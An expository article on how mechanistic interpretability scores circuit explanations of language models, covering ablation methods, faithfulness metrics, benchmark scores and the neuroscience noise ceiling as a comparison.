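# How Much Model Behavior a Mechanistic Explanation May Leave Unexplained

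## Mechanistic explanations and what they leave unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, or weights, come from training on data. Its designers choose the training procedure but not the resulting computation, so nobody can look up how a trained network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes behavioral study, which records only inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, which examines the internal signals and the weights behind them.

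Researchers cannot tell how a network works from its outputs alone. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in the random numbers used to start them. Two runs did the same task with 99% and 97% accuracy. In one, a single component was enough to carry the answer, while the smallest sufficient set the researchers found in the other had five components.

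A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal parts of a network that produce a behavior and describes what each part does. Researchers test the explanation by experimenting on the network, and some of the behavior is almost always missing when only the identified parts are active. How to interpret the missing behavior depends on how the network, the explanation and the test relate to one another.

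### From text to a prediction

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers. It is tiny compared with current models, but it remains a standard test case because researchers have analyzed its internals so often.

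The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each layer then adds to the vector at each position, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one and brings over a weighted mix of the information stored there. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each layer, 144 in all.

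After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The difference between two logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. A logit difference of 0 means even odds between two tokens, and a difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

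### The indirect-object task

A behavior here means what a model outputs, right or wrong, on a stated set of inputs, as measured by a stated quantity. In the best-studied example, the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...", where the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on a large set of such prompts, built from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. The main measure was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, equivalent to odds of roughly 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name.

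Choosing to explain the logit difference already leaves out some of the model's behavior. The right name received an average probability of 49%, so about half of the probability went to other tokens, mostly ones that are neither of the two names. The logit difference does not measure how the model arrives at those tokens, so an explanation of it need not cover them.

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads as the explanation. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is supposed to produce the behavior. They found it by working backward from the logits. They replaced the signal along one path at a time with the signal from a prompt with unrelated names, and kept the paths where this changed the logit difference most. Together the heads carry out a procedure that a person could follow, which is to find the names in the sentence, discard any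 name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

In the example, duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information indirectly. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "and", where the induction heads pick it up. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) fetch this record from the second "John" and use it to steer the three name-mover heads away from "John". The name movers attend to names earlier in the sentence and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, which is then mostly "Mary".

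Some heads fit the procedure less neatly. Negative name movers attend to the same names as the name movers but lower their logits, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes. The researchers also switched off all three name movers at once, expecting the behavior to collapse. It barely weakened, because eight other heads, the backup name movers, produced much of it.

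### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation switches off a component by replacing its signal with a value that removes the information the signal carried. A replacement is necessary because the rest of the network still needs an input from the component. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the common kinds. Zero ablation replaces the signal with zero, mean ablation with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its value on another prompt, drawn at random.

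Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, because later components may depend on a signal's usual level, which can be far from zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation and chose mean ablation instead. They computed the averages from prompts that keep the same template but contain three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Averaging removes information about which names appear and the fact that one occurred twice, but preserves what is constant across the prompts, such as the fact that a name appears at a given position.

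To test the circuit, the researchers feed the network an ordinary prompt and replace the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average. They do this position by position, so a head that belongs to the circuit only at the second "John" has its output replaced at every other position. The heads inside the circuit compute as usual, and the researchers read off the logits of the two names. If the circuit is a good explanation, these logits should resemble those of the intact network.

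This test covers only attention heads and leaves the MLP layers and everything else intact. That is a large concession, because GPT-2 small cannot do the task at all when every MLP layer after the first is removed. Wang and colleagues list the effect of the MLP layers among the things they do not understand. Their circuit explains which heads matter while the rest of the network functions normally.

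Faithfulness is how closely an explanation, run in place of the network, reproduces the network's own output. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes this from how well the circuit performs the task. The two are easy to confuse because GPT-2 small is usually right, but they differ when it is wrong. The model prefers the wrong name in about 7 out of 1,000 prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) traces a case in which it picks "Courtney" when "Sara" is correct. A circuit that answers "Sara" on that prompt does better at the task than the network, but it fails to explain the network's behavior because it gives a different answer.

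The three-step procedure, taken literally, never makes a mistake on these prompts, so it cannot fully explain a network that does. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare each circuit's choice with the network's choice rather than with the correct answer, and they count the prompts the network gets right separately from those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the published indirect-object circuit reproduced nearly all of the network's correct choices but failed to reproduce most of its errors.

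*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that a faithful circuit may still omit parts of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that contains two identical circuits in parallel and gives the right output if either works. An explanation that names only one circuit would be perfectly faithful, because that circuit reproduces the output completely. A researcher would discover the omission only by also ablating the named circuit in the full network and finding that the behavior persists, much as it did with the backup name movers.

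### The residue and where it comes from

The residue is the part of a behavior or internal signal that an explanation does not reproduce. Some residue is normal. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) treat an explanation as a human-readable program that should match the network step by step. They call agreement on every input "much too strong in practice", so they require each step to agree with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a stated error rate.

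A residue means little unless we know what it is a share of. In Palumbo and colleagues' scheme, it is a share of inputs. For the indirect-object circuit, it is usually a share of the average logit difference. For a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that rewrites an internal signal as a sum of a few features, it can be a share of the variation in that signal. A residue of one tenth means something different in each case, and none of the three measures can be converted into another.

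A mechanistic explanation can leave some of a model's behavior unexplained for four reasons: random variation, a missing mechanism, an artifact of the test, and structure too fine for the permitted kind of explanation to capture.

Random variation is familiar in brain research, where the same stimulus evokes a somewhat different response each time. Neuroscientists allow for it with a noise ceiling, the best score a perfect model could reach against noisy data. By contrast, researchers usually treat a language model's computation from prompt to logits as deterministic, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) do in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Experimental results can still vary by chance with the choice of prompts and, under resampling, the replacement values. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from one pool and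 used each to search for a circuit. The circuits differed, although the network and the task were the same. A more principled way of ranking connections reduced the disagreement, which suggests that part of it came from the search method.

The most hopeful diagnosis is that an explanation is incomplete, meaning that adding a mechanism it omits would leave less behavior unexplained. Zhang and colleagues found such a case in the published indirect-object circuit. When they restored attention heads that the circuit leaves out, many of the network's errors reappeared. Some of these heads carry information about the object in the sentence, which has no role in the three-step procedure. When the researchers replaced that information with the corresponding information for the word "snack", the circuit often went back to the correct name.

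The unexplained behavior can also be an artifact of the test. Li and Janson note that an ablation deletes information, as intended, but can also "spoof" later components by giving them a value that suggests a different prompt, or a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Damage from spoofing counts against the explanation even though the ablated component may have contributed little.

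In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show that the ablation method can change which connections a circuit must include. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it under resampling, which puts back an identical value. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

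Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup name movers are a by-product of training with dropout, which disables random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation. They varied a component's signal gradually, rather than changing it in one step as an ordinary ablation does, and found later components whose contributions changed roughly linearly in the opposite direction. Seven of the ten heads in the indirect-object circuit that their intervention could reach behaved this way. These components already oppose the signal in the intact network, so removing the signal also removes their opposition, and the network appears to repair itself. On this account, an ablation understates the importance of the part it removes, because the loss of that part's signal is partly offset by the loss of the opposition to it.

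The remaining source of unexplained behavior is structure too fine for the permitted kind of explanation to capture. Wu and colleagues compared circuits across different wordings, or templates, of the same task. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small (a singular verb after "the book", a plural one after "the books"), the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. Since a task can be worded in endless ways, they doubt that anyone can find one comprehensive circuit for it. A separate circuit for every template might leave less unexplained, but the aim was a single compact circuit. Residue that no explanation of the permitted kind can remove is irreducible only relative to that kind.

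Whether unexplained behavior counts as a missing mechanism or as structure too fine to capture depends partly on how large an explanation one accepts. Zhang and colleagues repaired the indirect-object circuit by adding 63 combinations of head and position to an explanation that began with 26 heads. Someone who accepts explanations of that size will say the original was unfinished, while someone who insists on a circuit small enough to hold in mind may say that no such circuit could account for the errors.

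When an explanation falls short, it helps to know the highest score it could have reached, given the test, the permitted size of the explanation and chance. If a perfect score was unreachable, measuring the shortfall from it exaggerates what the explanation lacks. The cause of the shortfall also matters, since adding more attention heads to the explanation will not fix a shortfall that the ablation itself created.

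## How circuit scores count unexplained behavior

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect-object task, which consists of 26 attention heads, reproduced 87% of the network's average logit difference and left 13% unexplained. Those figures depend on the heads, but also on which quantity the researchers measured, what they counted as zero, and how they combined many prompts into one number. With other choices, the same heads would have scored differently, in some cases above 100%.

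### Choosing a baseline

The 87% is a case of logit difference recovered. If D stands for a logit difference averaged over all the prompts, the formula is

logit difference recovered = D(circuit) / D(network)

Here D(circuit) is the value with everything outside the circuit ablated. The residue, one minus the score, is a share of the network's average preference for the correct name. In the indirect-object test, that preference was 3.56 for the whole network and 87% of that, or about 3.1, for the circuit. The circuit therefore favored the correct name by odds of roughly 22 to 1, compared with roughly 35 to 1 for the whole network.

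This formula places zero at even odds between the two names, but a network that has lost all the relevant information need not end up there. Suppose researchers ablate every component with signals from a corrupted prompt, a near copy of the original in which the other name is correct. The network will then favor the other name, and D will be negative. If they ablate only the attention heads and use average signals, the network may still lean toward the correct name. To allow for this, researchers subtract a baseline:

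faithfulness = [D(circuit) − D(baseline)] / [D(network) − D(baseline)]

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) adopted this formula for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), a public comparison of methods for finding circuits. Their baseline is the network with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than that baseline and 1 if its logit difference matches the full network's.

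Take a network with a logit difference of 4.0 and a circuit with 3.0. The residue depends on the baseline as follows.

| Baseline | D(baseline) | Score | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.0 / 4.0 = 75% | 25% of the network's logit difference |
| Corrupted input | −4.0 | 7.0 / 8.0 = 87.5% | 12.5% of the gap between original and corrupted input |
| Ablated network | 2.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 = 50% | 50% of the gap between intact and ablated network |

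The circuit's logit difference is 1.0 below the network's in every row. The corrupted baseline halves the residue because the network switches from favoring one name to favoring the other, which doubles the denominator. With the ablated baseline, half of the logit difference remains when every candidate component is off. The circuit gets no credit for that half, so the missing 1.0 is a larger share of the rest.

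The corrupted baseline suits studies of how the network tells two prompts apart, while the ablated baseline suits studies of what the candidate components add to the rest of the network.

The score becomes unreliable when the baseline is close to the network's own value, because the denominator is then almost zero. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) encountered this problem in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* with prompts that place objects in colored boxes and ask what one box contains. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ablated network scored almost the same as the intact one, so two random resamples of the same 200 test prompts could give faithfulness scores about 122 percentage points apart. Rai and colleagues dropped the comparison that relied on these prompts.

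### Loss, divergence and answer agreement

Some researchers score an explanation by its loss, the penalty that training reduces. For a network that gives probabilities, the loss on one input is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. It is 0 for a network that is certain and right, and it grows without limit for one that is confident and wrong. The corresponding score is

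loss recovered = [L(baseline) − L(explanation)] / [L(baseline) − L(network)]

where L is the average loss. The residue is a share of the extra loss that the baseline has over the network.

Both loss and the logit difference depend on a correct answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does not. It compares the network's probability P with the circuit's probability Q for every token t in the vocabulary:

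KL divergence = sum over t of P(t) × ln[P(t) / Q(t)]

The result is 0 only if all the probabilities match. It therefore also covers the tokens that a difference between two logits ignores.

Researchers can express KL divergence as a share by dividing it by the baseline's divergence. Suppose the two names in the worked example are the only possible tokens. The network gives the correct name a probability of 98.2% and the circuit gives it 95.3%. The divergence is about 0.012, which is 0.3% of the corrupted baseline's divergence and 17% of the ablated baseline's. The corresponding residues in logit difference were 12.5% and 50%. KL divergence makes this circuit look better because both probabilities are close to 1, where a change of one logit barely changes the probability.

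One argument against counting every difference in the output is that signals inside a network can interfere with one another in ways that look random and don't affect average performance. An explanation that omits this interference will have a worse KL divergence, even if it correctly explains why the network does well on the task. The interference matters for predicting individual outputs but may not matter for explaining average performance.

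Answer agreement is the share of prompts on which the circuit favors the same answer as the network. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, use a close relative called interchange intervention accuracy. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the original prompt's answer a higher logit than the corrupted prompt's answer:

accuracy = share of prompts with logit(original answer) > logit(corrupted answer)

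Accuracy is measured against the correct label, so it equals agreement with the network only where the network is right. The circuit in the worked example would score 100% and leave no residue whether its logit difference was 3.0 or 0.1 on every prompt. Arora and colleagues note that the logit difference can reflect partial effects too small to change the answer.

### How averages hide errors

Suppose the network has a logit difference of 4.0 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has 8.0 on one and 0 on the other. The circuit recovers 200% on the first prompt and 0% on the second, so the average is 100% and the residue is zero, even though the circuit missed the network's logit difference by 4.0 both times. The errors cancel because one is positive and the other negative. KL divergence avoids this problem because it is never negative.

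*Query Circuits* (2025) deals with circuits for the answer to a single prompt, so errors on different prompts can't cancel out in an average. It divides the absolute difference between the network's and the circuit's outputs by the gap between the network's outputs on the original and corrupted inputs, then caps the result and reverses the scale so that higher is better. With a cap at 1, a prompt where the circuit recovers 200% of the gap and one where it recovers 0% would both score zero, and so would their average.

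The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose that on one prompt the network has a logit difference of 4.0 and the circuit has 3.0, for a score of 75%. On another, the network has 0.1 and the circuit has 0.5, for 500%. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%, while averaging the two percentages gives 288%. The second prompt dominates the average of percentages because the network has almost no preference on it, which makes the denominator very small.

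### Retesting the indirect-object circuit

In 2024, Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit and varied the method. Wang and colleagues had obtained their 87% by ablating nodes, which are whole components. They replaced each node's signal with an average signal, separately for each token position.

An alternative is to ablate edges, the connections between components. Ablating a node sends the replacement signal to every later component, while ablating an edge sends it only to the component at the end of that connection. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges, so edge ablation is arguably the fairer test, and it gave substantially higher scores. Miller and colleagues consider ablating edges at specific token positions closest to the original hypothesis, and the median score with that method was well over 100%. A score above 100% means the residue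 is negative, because the circuit's output favors the correct name more strongly than the whole network's does. This happens when the omitted parts, on balance, reduce the preference for the correct name, or when the replacement signals increase it.

Scores were lower with signals resampled from single prompts than with average signals, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating the omitted parts without regard to token position also consistently lowered the score.

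The score depended even on the details of the averaging. Wang and colleagues had computed their replacement signals from about seven prompts per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more prompts. It was higher for prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store ..." than for those that begin with "When Mary and John". It was also substantially higher when Miller and colleagues averaged percentages over prompts than when they averaged logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues had done.

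Scores varied widely from prompt to prompt under any one method. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts. An average of 13% unexplained therefore doesn't indicate how much behavior the circuit leaves unexplained on any given prompt.

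Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They recommend ablating edges when a circuit consists of edges, and respecting token positions when the circuit specifies them. They see no single right choice of replacement value. Zero ablation requires the indirect-object circuit to include the mechanism that makes the network output a name at all, while mean ablation tests only the choice between names.

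### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to minimize spoofing, the damage that misleading replacement signals cause. They replace a component's signal with a constant, a*, that is the same for every prompt and keeps the network's output as close as possible to the original:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss between the network with its component fixed at a and the intact network

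There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's average signal and improve it by gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search.

Optimal ablation replaces a signal with a constant, which carries no information about the prompt, so it deletes as much information as zero, mean or resample ablation. It also does the least damage of any method that ignores the prompt. Zero and the mean are constants, so the best constant does at least as well as either. A resampled signal is a random draw from many constants, and the average damage over the draws cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. If another method does more damage than optimal ablation, the excess comes from misleading values, not lost information.

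Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33% of the loss from mean ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling and 11% of the loss from zero ablation. So about two thirds of the loss under mean ablation and almost nine tenths under zero ablation came from the ablation method itself.

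Li and Janson do not claim to have removed the problem entirely, because any value may convey some information to later components. Optimal ablation can also improve the ablated network's predictions, because its constants are fitted to the task and can be a good compromise between the possible inputs. A small residue under optimal ablation is good evidence that the omitted components carry little needed information about the individual prompt, but weaker evidence that the circuit would work with less helpful constants.

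### Causal scrubbing and the parenthesis checker

The scores so far test whether a set of components is sufficient. Causal scrubbing tests a more detailed hypothesis that also includes what information each component carries. Suppose the hypothesis is that a head's signal carries only whether a string has as many opening as closing parentheses. Its signal on one string should then be able to replace its signal on any other string with the same answer. Researchers make all the swaps allowed under the hypothesis and give random signals to the parts that are unimportant under it. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

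Researchers rewrite the network as a tree with a separate branch for every path from input to output, so that they can swap signals on one path without disturbing the others. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

An early application examined a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. The network classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". It was 99.99% accurate on random strings, 26% of which were balanced. The researchers believed that it combined two tests. One checked that the string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other checked that, counting from the right, opening parentheses never outnumbered closing ones.

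Their broad hypothesis, which assigned the first test to two heads and the second test to a third, recovered 88% of the loss. The figure rose to 93% when they added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. They then specified how the heads compute their tests from earlier signals, and this more detailed hypothesis recovered only 72%. The table compares these results with a constant guess that every string has a 26% chance of being balanced.

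| Prediction | Average loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Broad hypothesis, corrected | about 0.3 | 93% |
| Broad hypothesis | about 0.5 | 88% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% |
| Detailed hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% |
| Network's answers shuffled among strings | 4.30 | 0% |

An explanation can recover 72% of the loss and still do worse than a constant guess because the baseline that scores zero is so poor. For this baseline, the researchers gave each string the network's answer to some other string. About 39% of the answers were then wrong, and the network is so confident that the wrong answers had an average loss of about 11, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of roughly 1 in 70,000. A constant guess uses no information about the string, but it avoids nearly all of this loss because it is never so confident. On this scale, even the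 broad hypothesis, at 88%, is barely better than the constant guess.

The explanation can still contain information. When the researchers tested only the detailed account of the first two heads, the scrubbed network's loss was 0.56, almost the same as for the constant guess. But its accuracy was 87%, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The network lost most of this advantage in the loss score because it was very confident when it was wrong. One defense of the 72% result is the plausible but untested prediction that a simple rescaling of the scrubbed network's confidence would probably bring its loss well below that of the constant guess.

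The detailed hypothesis was also tested more strictly. The third head signals "unbalanced" if it detects a violation anywhere in the string. Under the detailed hypothesis, the researchers could draw the head's input separately at each of up to 40 positions, and one misleading signal could be enough to change the answer, so small inaccuracies in the hypothesis accumulated. A lower score for a more specific explanation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the researchers understood less.

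Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis, for the same reason that prompts at 200% and 0% average to 100%. If the swaps improve the network's performance on some inputs and worsen it on others, the average loss may not change. Later researchers built small artificial examples in which this happened.

### Testing a circuit on other versions of its task

A circuit score applies to the prompts used in the test, which are usually similar to the prompts researchers used to find the circuit. Rai and colleagues tested circuits on different prompts for the same task. They built 32 variants of four tasks, including the indirect-object task with three names instead of two, and addition problems written in words instead of symbols. They searched for a circuit for each variant using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients.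 They kept the top 5% of connections and tested each circuit on other variants of the same task in up to three models.

A transfer failed if the circuit from one variant scored lower on a second variant than the circuit found there, by more than resampling the test prompts could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only and 7 in neither. In the most striking example, the prompt listed eight objects in eight boxes and asked for the contents of one box. A circuit that Rai and colleagues found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Its residue grew from 7% to 73%, although both sets of questions fit the same task description.

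Faithfulness turned negative when circuits were tested on a different task. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for completing repeated sequences of names scored −0.47 on the indirect-object task. It did worse than the network with everything ablated, so the residue is 147% of the gap between the ablated and intact networks. A negative score therefore indicates that the parts left in the circuit push the output the wrong way, not only that other parts are missing.

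The same experiments showed that a high-scoring circuit can be two explanations combined. When Rai and colleagues searched on an equal mixture of name sequences and indirect-object prompts, they got one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.63 on both tasks, matching the indirect-object circuit's score on its own task. Nearly all the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits. The pattern held for most pairs of tasks, but it weakened under a cruder method of estimating importance.

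The number of mechanisms behind one task is harder to determine. The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence for different mechanisms, but their circuits still shared many connections. Their median overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions. When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other.

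Wu and colleagues found that different templates trigger different circuits. They conclude that if a task has no single circuit, adjusting the circuit found with one set of prompts may not reliably change the model's behavior on the whole task.

### Scores over many circuit sizes

A larger circuit usually leaves less unexplained, so a score for one circuit depends on where the researcher stopped adding parts. Mueller and colleagues remove that choice by testing a method at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the connections, their two scores are

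circuit performance ratio (CPR) = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

circuit-model distance (CMD) = area under |1 − f(k)|, for k from 0 to 1

In practice, Mueller and colleagues join the measured points with straight lines. CPR is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. CMD is the average residue over all sizes, as a share of the gap between the ablated and intact networks. Overshoot also counts as residue, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores because researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes. CPR suits finding components that improve performance, and CMD suits explaining everything the network does on the task, including the effects of components that hurt performance.

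If a method's circuits score 200% at half the sizes and 0% at the other half, its CPR and CMD are both 1. CMD therefore detects errors that cancel across sizes, but not errors that cancel across prompts, because f is already an average over prompts.

Both scores give large circuits far more weight than small ones. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the connections, where almost any ordering has begun to recover the behavior. Arora and colleagues calculate that a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25, and a CMD of 0.75, merely because its faithfulness climbs from 0 to 1 over that range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 1% of the connections and everything with 2% would have a CMD of 0.014, close to perfect. But a CMD near zero is compatible with a circuit far too large for anyone to follow. Even 1% of the connections is 325 in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 in the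 graph that Rai and colleagues use, and about 10,000 in Llama-3.1-8B.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from an open competition on the benchmark. On the indirect-object task, the best CMD in each of four models was between 0.01 and 0.03. The best CMD for Llama-3.1-8B on difficult grade-school science questions was 0.18. A random ordering scored between 0.68 and 0.75 across all model and task combinations.

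In the competition results, one gradient-based method had a CMD of 0.04 and a CPR of 3.20 on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B. No single series of circuits can have both scores, because CPR can exceed 1 by at most the value of CMD. The scores must come from different series, most likely one chosen for helpful components and the other for components with strong effects, whether helpful or harmful. A method's best CPR and best CMD therefore may not describe the same explanation.

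By September 2026 the leading entry was Matryoshka attribution. Arora and colleagues train an importance score for every component by repeatedly keeping a random number of the top components and ablating the others. The method's average CPR was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its circuits must therefore have had an average CMD of at least 4.6, which means their logit differences overshot the network's by several times the gap they were meant to explain. Arora and colleagues list overshoot and the weight CPR puts on large circuits as flaws of the metric. They propose measuring accuracy instead, on a logarithmic scale of circuit size, so that going from 1% to 2% of the components counts as much as going from 10% to 20%.

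*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared the published Matryoshka circuits with circuits from its own method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task. The circuits in this comparison were made up of whole components, not connections. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, but most of its lead was overshoot. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution, so the average CMD was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. A random ordering did better than 0.92 in the 2025 competition, although the test data were different.

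CMD does not always favor the more useful curve. Vaidyanathan and colleagues plot two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first rises from the smallest circuits onward, so it is plainly better for someone who wants a small circuit. The second stays at zero up to about 1% of the components and then overshoots 1. CPR and CMD both rank the second curve slightly ahead. The researchers' own summary, which caps faithfulness at 1 and uses a logarithmic scale for circuit size, ranks the first curve ahead, 0.76 to 0.59.

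They also ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the network intact. Their "kill" score divides the resulting drop in logit difference by the drop from ablating every candidate component. One minus this score is the share of the behavior that survives without the circuit, which faithfulness does not measure. On fifteen combinations of model and task, Matryoshka attribution had the better faithfulness in eight, but JuntaLearner had the better kill score in twelve. Each method did better on the test that resembled its training. Matryoshka attribution learns by ablating everything outside the circuit, and JuntaLearner learns by ablating the circuit.

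All these scores compare outputs, and none confirms that a method found the right connections. The benchmark includes one model that its designers trained to implement a known circuit, so a method's connections can be checked against that circuit. In the 2025 competition, the best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time, compared with 44% for a random ordering. The same method had a CMD of 0.03 or less on the indirect-object task in all four ordinary models. Ordinary models have no known circuit to compare with, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the best and worst possible values of CPR and CMD are difficult to anticipate.

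## The noise ceiling in neuroscience

Neuroscientists can estimate the best score a model of the brain could reach by presenting the same stimulus several times and measuring how much of the response recurs. Their encoding models predict how strongly a part of the brain, such as a single neuron or a voxel, will respond to a picture, a sound or a story. A voxel is a small block of tissue whose activity functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks through changes in blood oxygen.

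The response to the same stimulus varies from one presentation to the next because neurons fire partly at random, and because other brain activity, breathing and the recording device also affect the measurement. A model that receives only the stimulus can't predict this variation, so even a perfect model of how the stimulus drives the response scores below 1.

The usual score is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely predictions and responses rise and fall together. It ignores differences in scale and average level, and its square is the share of variance that the model explains. *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) points out that a correlation of 0.5 could come from an excellent model of noisy recordings or a poor model of clean ones.

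### Signal, noise and the ceiling formula

Suppose a monkey looks at a few hundred pictures, n times each, while researchers record one neuron. The signal for a picture is the neuron's average response over endless repeats, and the noise is the difference between the signal and the response on one trial. Let S be the variance of the signal across pictures and N the variance of the noise across trials. Averaging n trials leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by n, so the averaged response has variance S + N/n.

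*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives the ceiling by working out which prediction would correlate best with that average. A prediction that depends only on the picture can't follow the noise, so its covariance with the recorded response (how much the two vary together) comes entirely from the signal. Among predictions with the same variance, the covariance is highest for the signal itself, suitably rescaled. The covariance of the signal with the averaged response is S, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

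ceiling = S / [√S × √(S + N/n)] = √[S / (S + N/n)]

The fraction under the last square root is the share of the averaged response's variance that is signal, which psychologists call reliability. It is the largest share of variance any model of the stimulus can explain, and its square root is the highest correlation such a model can reach.

If S = 4, N = 4 and n = 4, averaging cuts the noise variance to 1, so the total variance is 5 and the reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. The ceiling on the correlation is √0.80, or 0.894. A model that correlates with the averages at 0.80 explains 64% of their variance, which is 80% of the variance that can be explained. It leaves 36% of the variance unexplained, of which 20 percentage points are noise and 16 are signal that the model misses.

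The ceiling depends on the recording as much as on the neuron. For the same S and N, a model that captures 80% of the signal variance gets quite different raw scores depending on how many trials the researchers average.

| Trials averaged | Noise variance left | Explainable variance | Ceiling (correlation) | Model's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% | 0.707 | 0.632 |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.894 | 0.800 |
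| 16 | 0.25 | 94% | 0.970 | 0.868 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 99% | 0.995 | 0.890 |

This ceiling accounts only for noise in the test data. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) notes that it assumes unlimited training data. Researchers fit encoding models to limited, noisy recordings, so even a model of exactly the right form will usually fall somewhat short of the ceiling.

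### Split halves and the missing square root

Nobody can observe the signal directly, so researchers estimate the ceiling from the repeats. One common method divides the trials for each stimulus into two random halves, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages. In the example, each half contains two trials, and its average has a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 2. The halves share the signal but not the noise, so their correlation is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.667.

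That figure is the reliability of an average of two trials, and the researchers want the reliability of four. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens to a reliability r when the number of trials grows by a factor of k:

new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Doubling the trials gives 2 × 0.667 / 1.667, or 0.80, and the square root is again 0.894. Charles Spearman and William Brown published the method in 1910 to separate real differences between people from noise in their mental test scores. The test questions correspond to trials and the people to stimuli.

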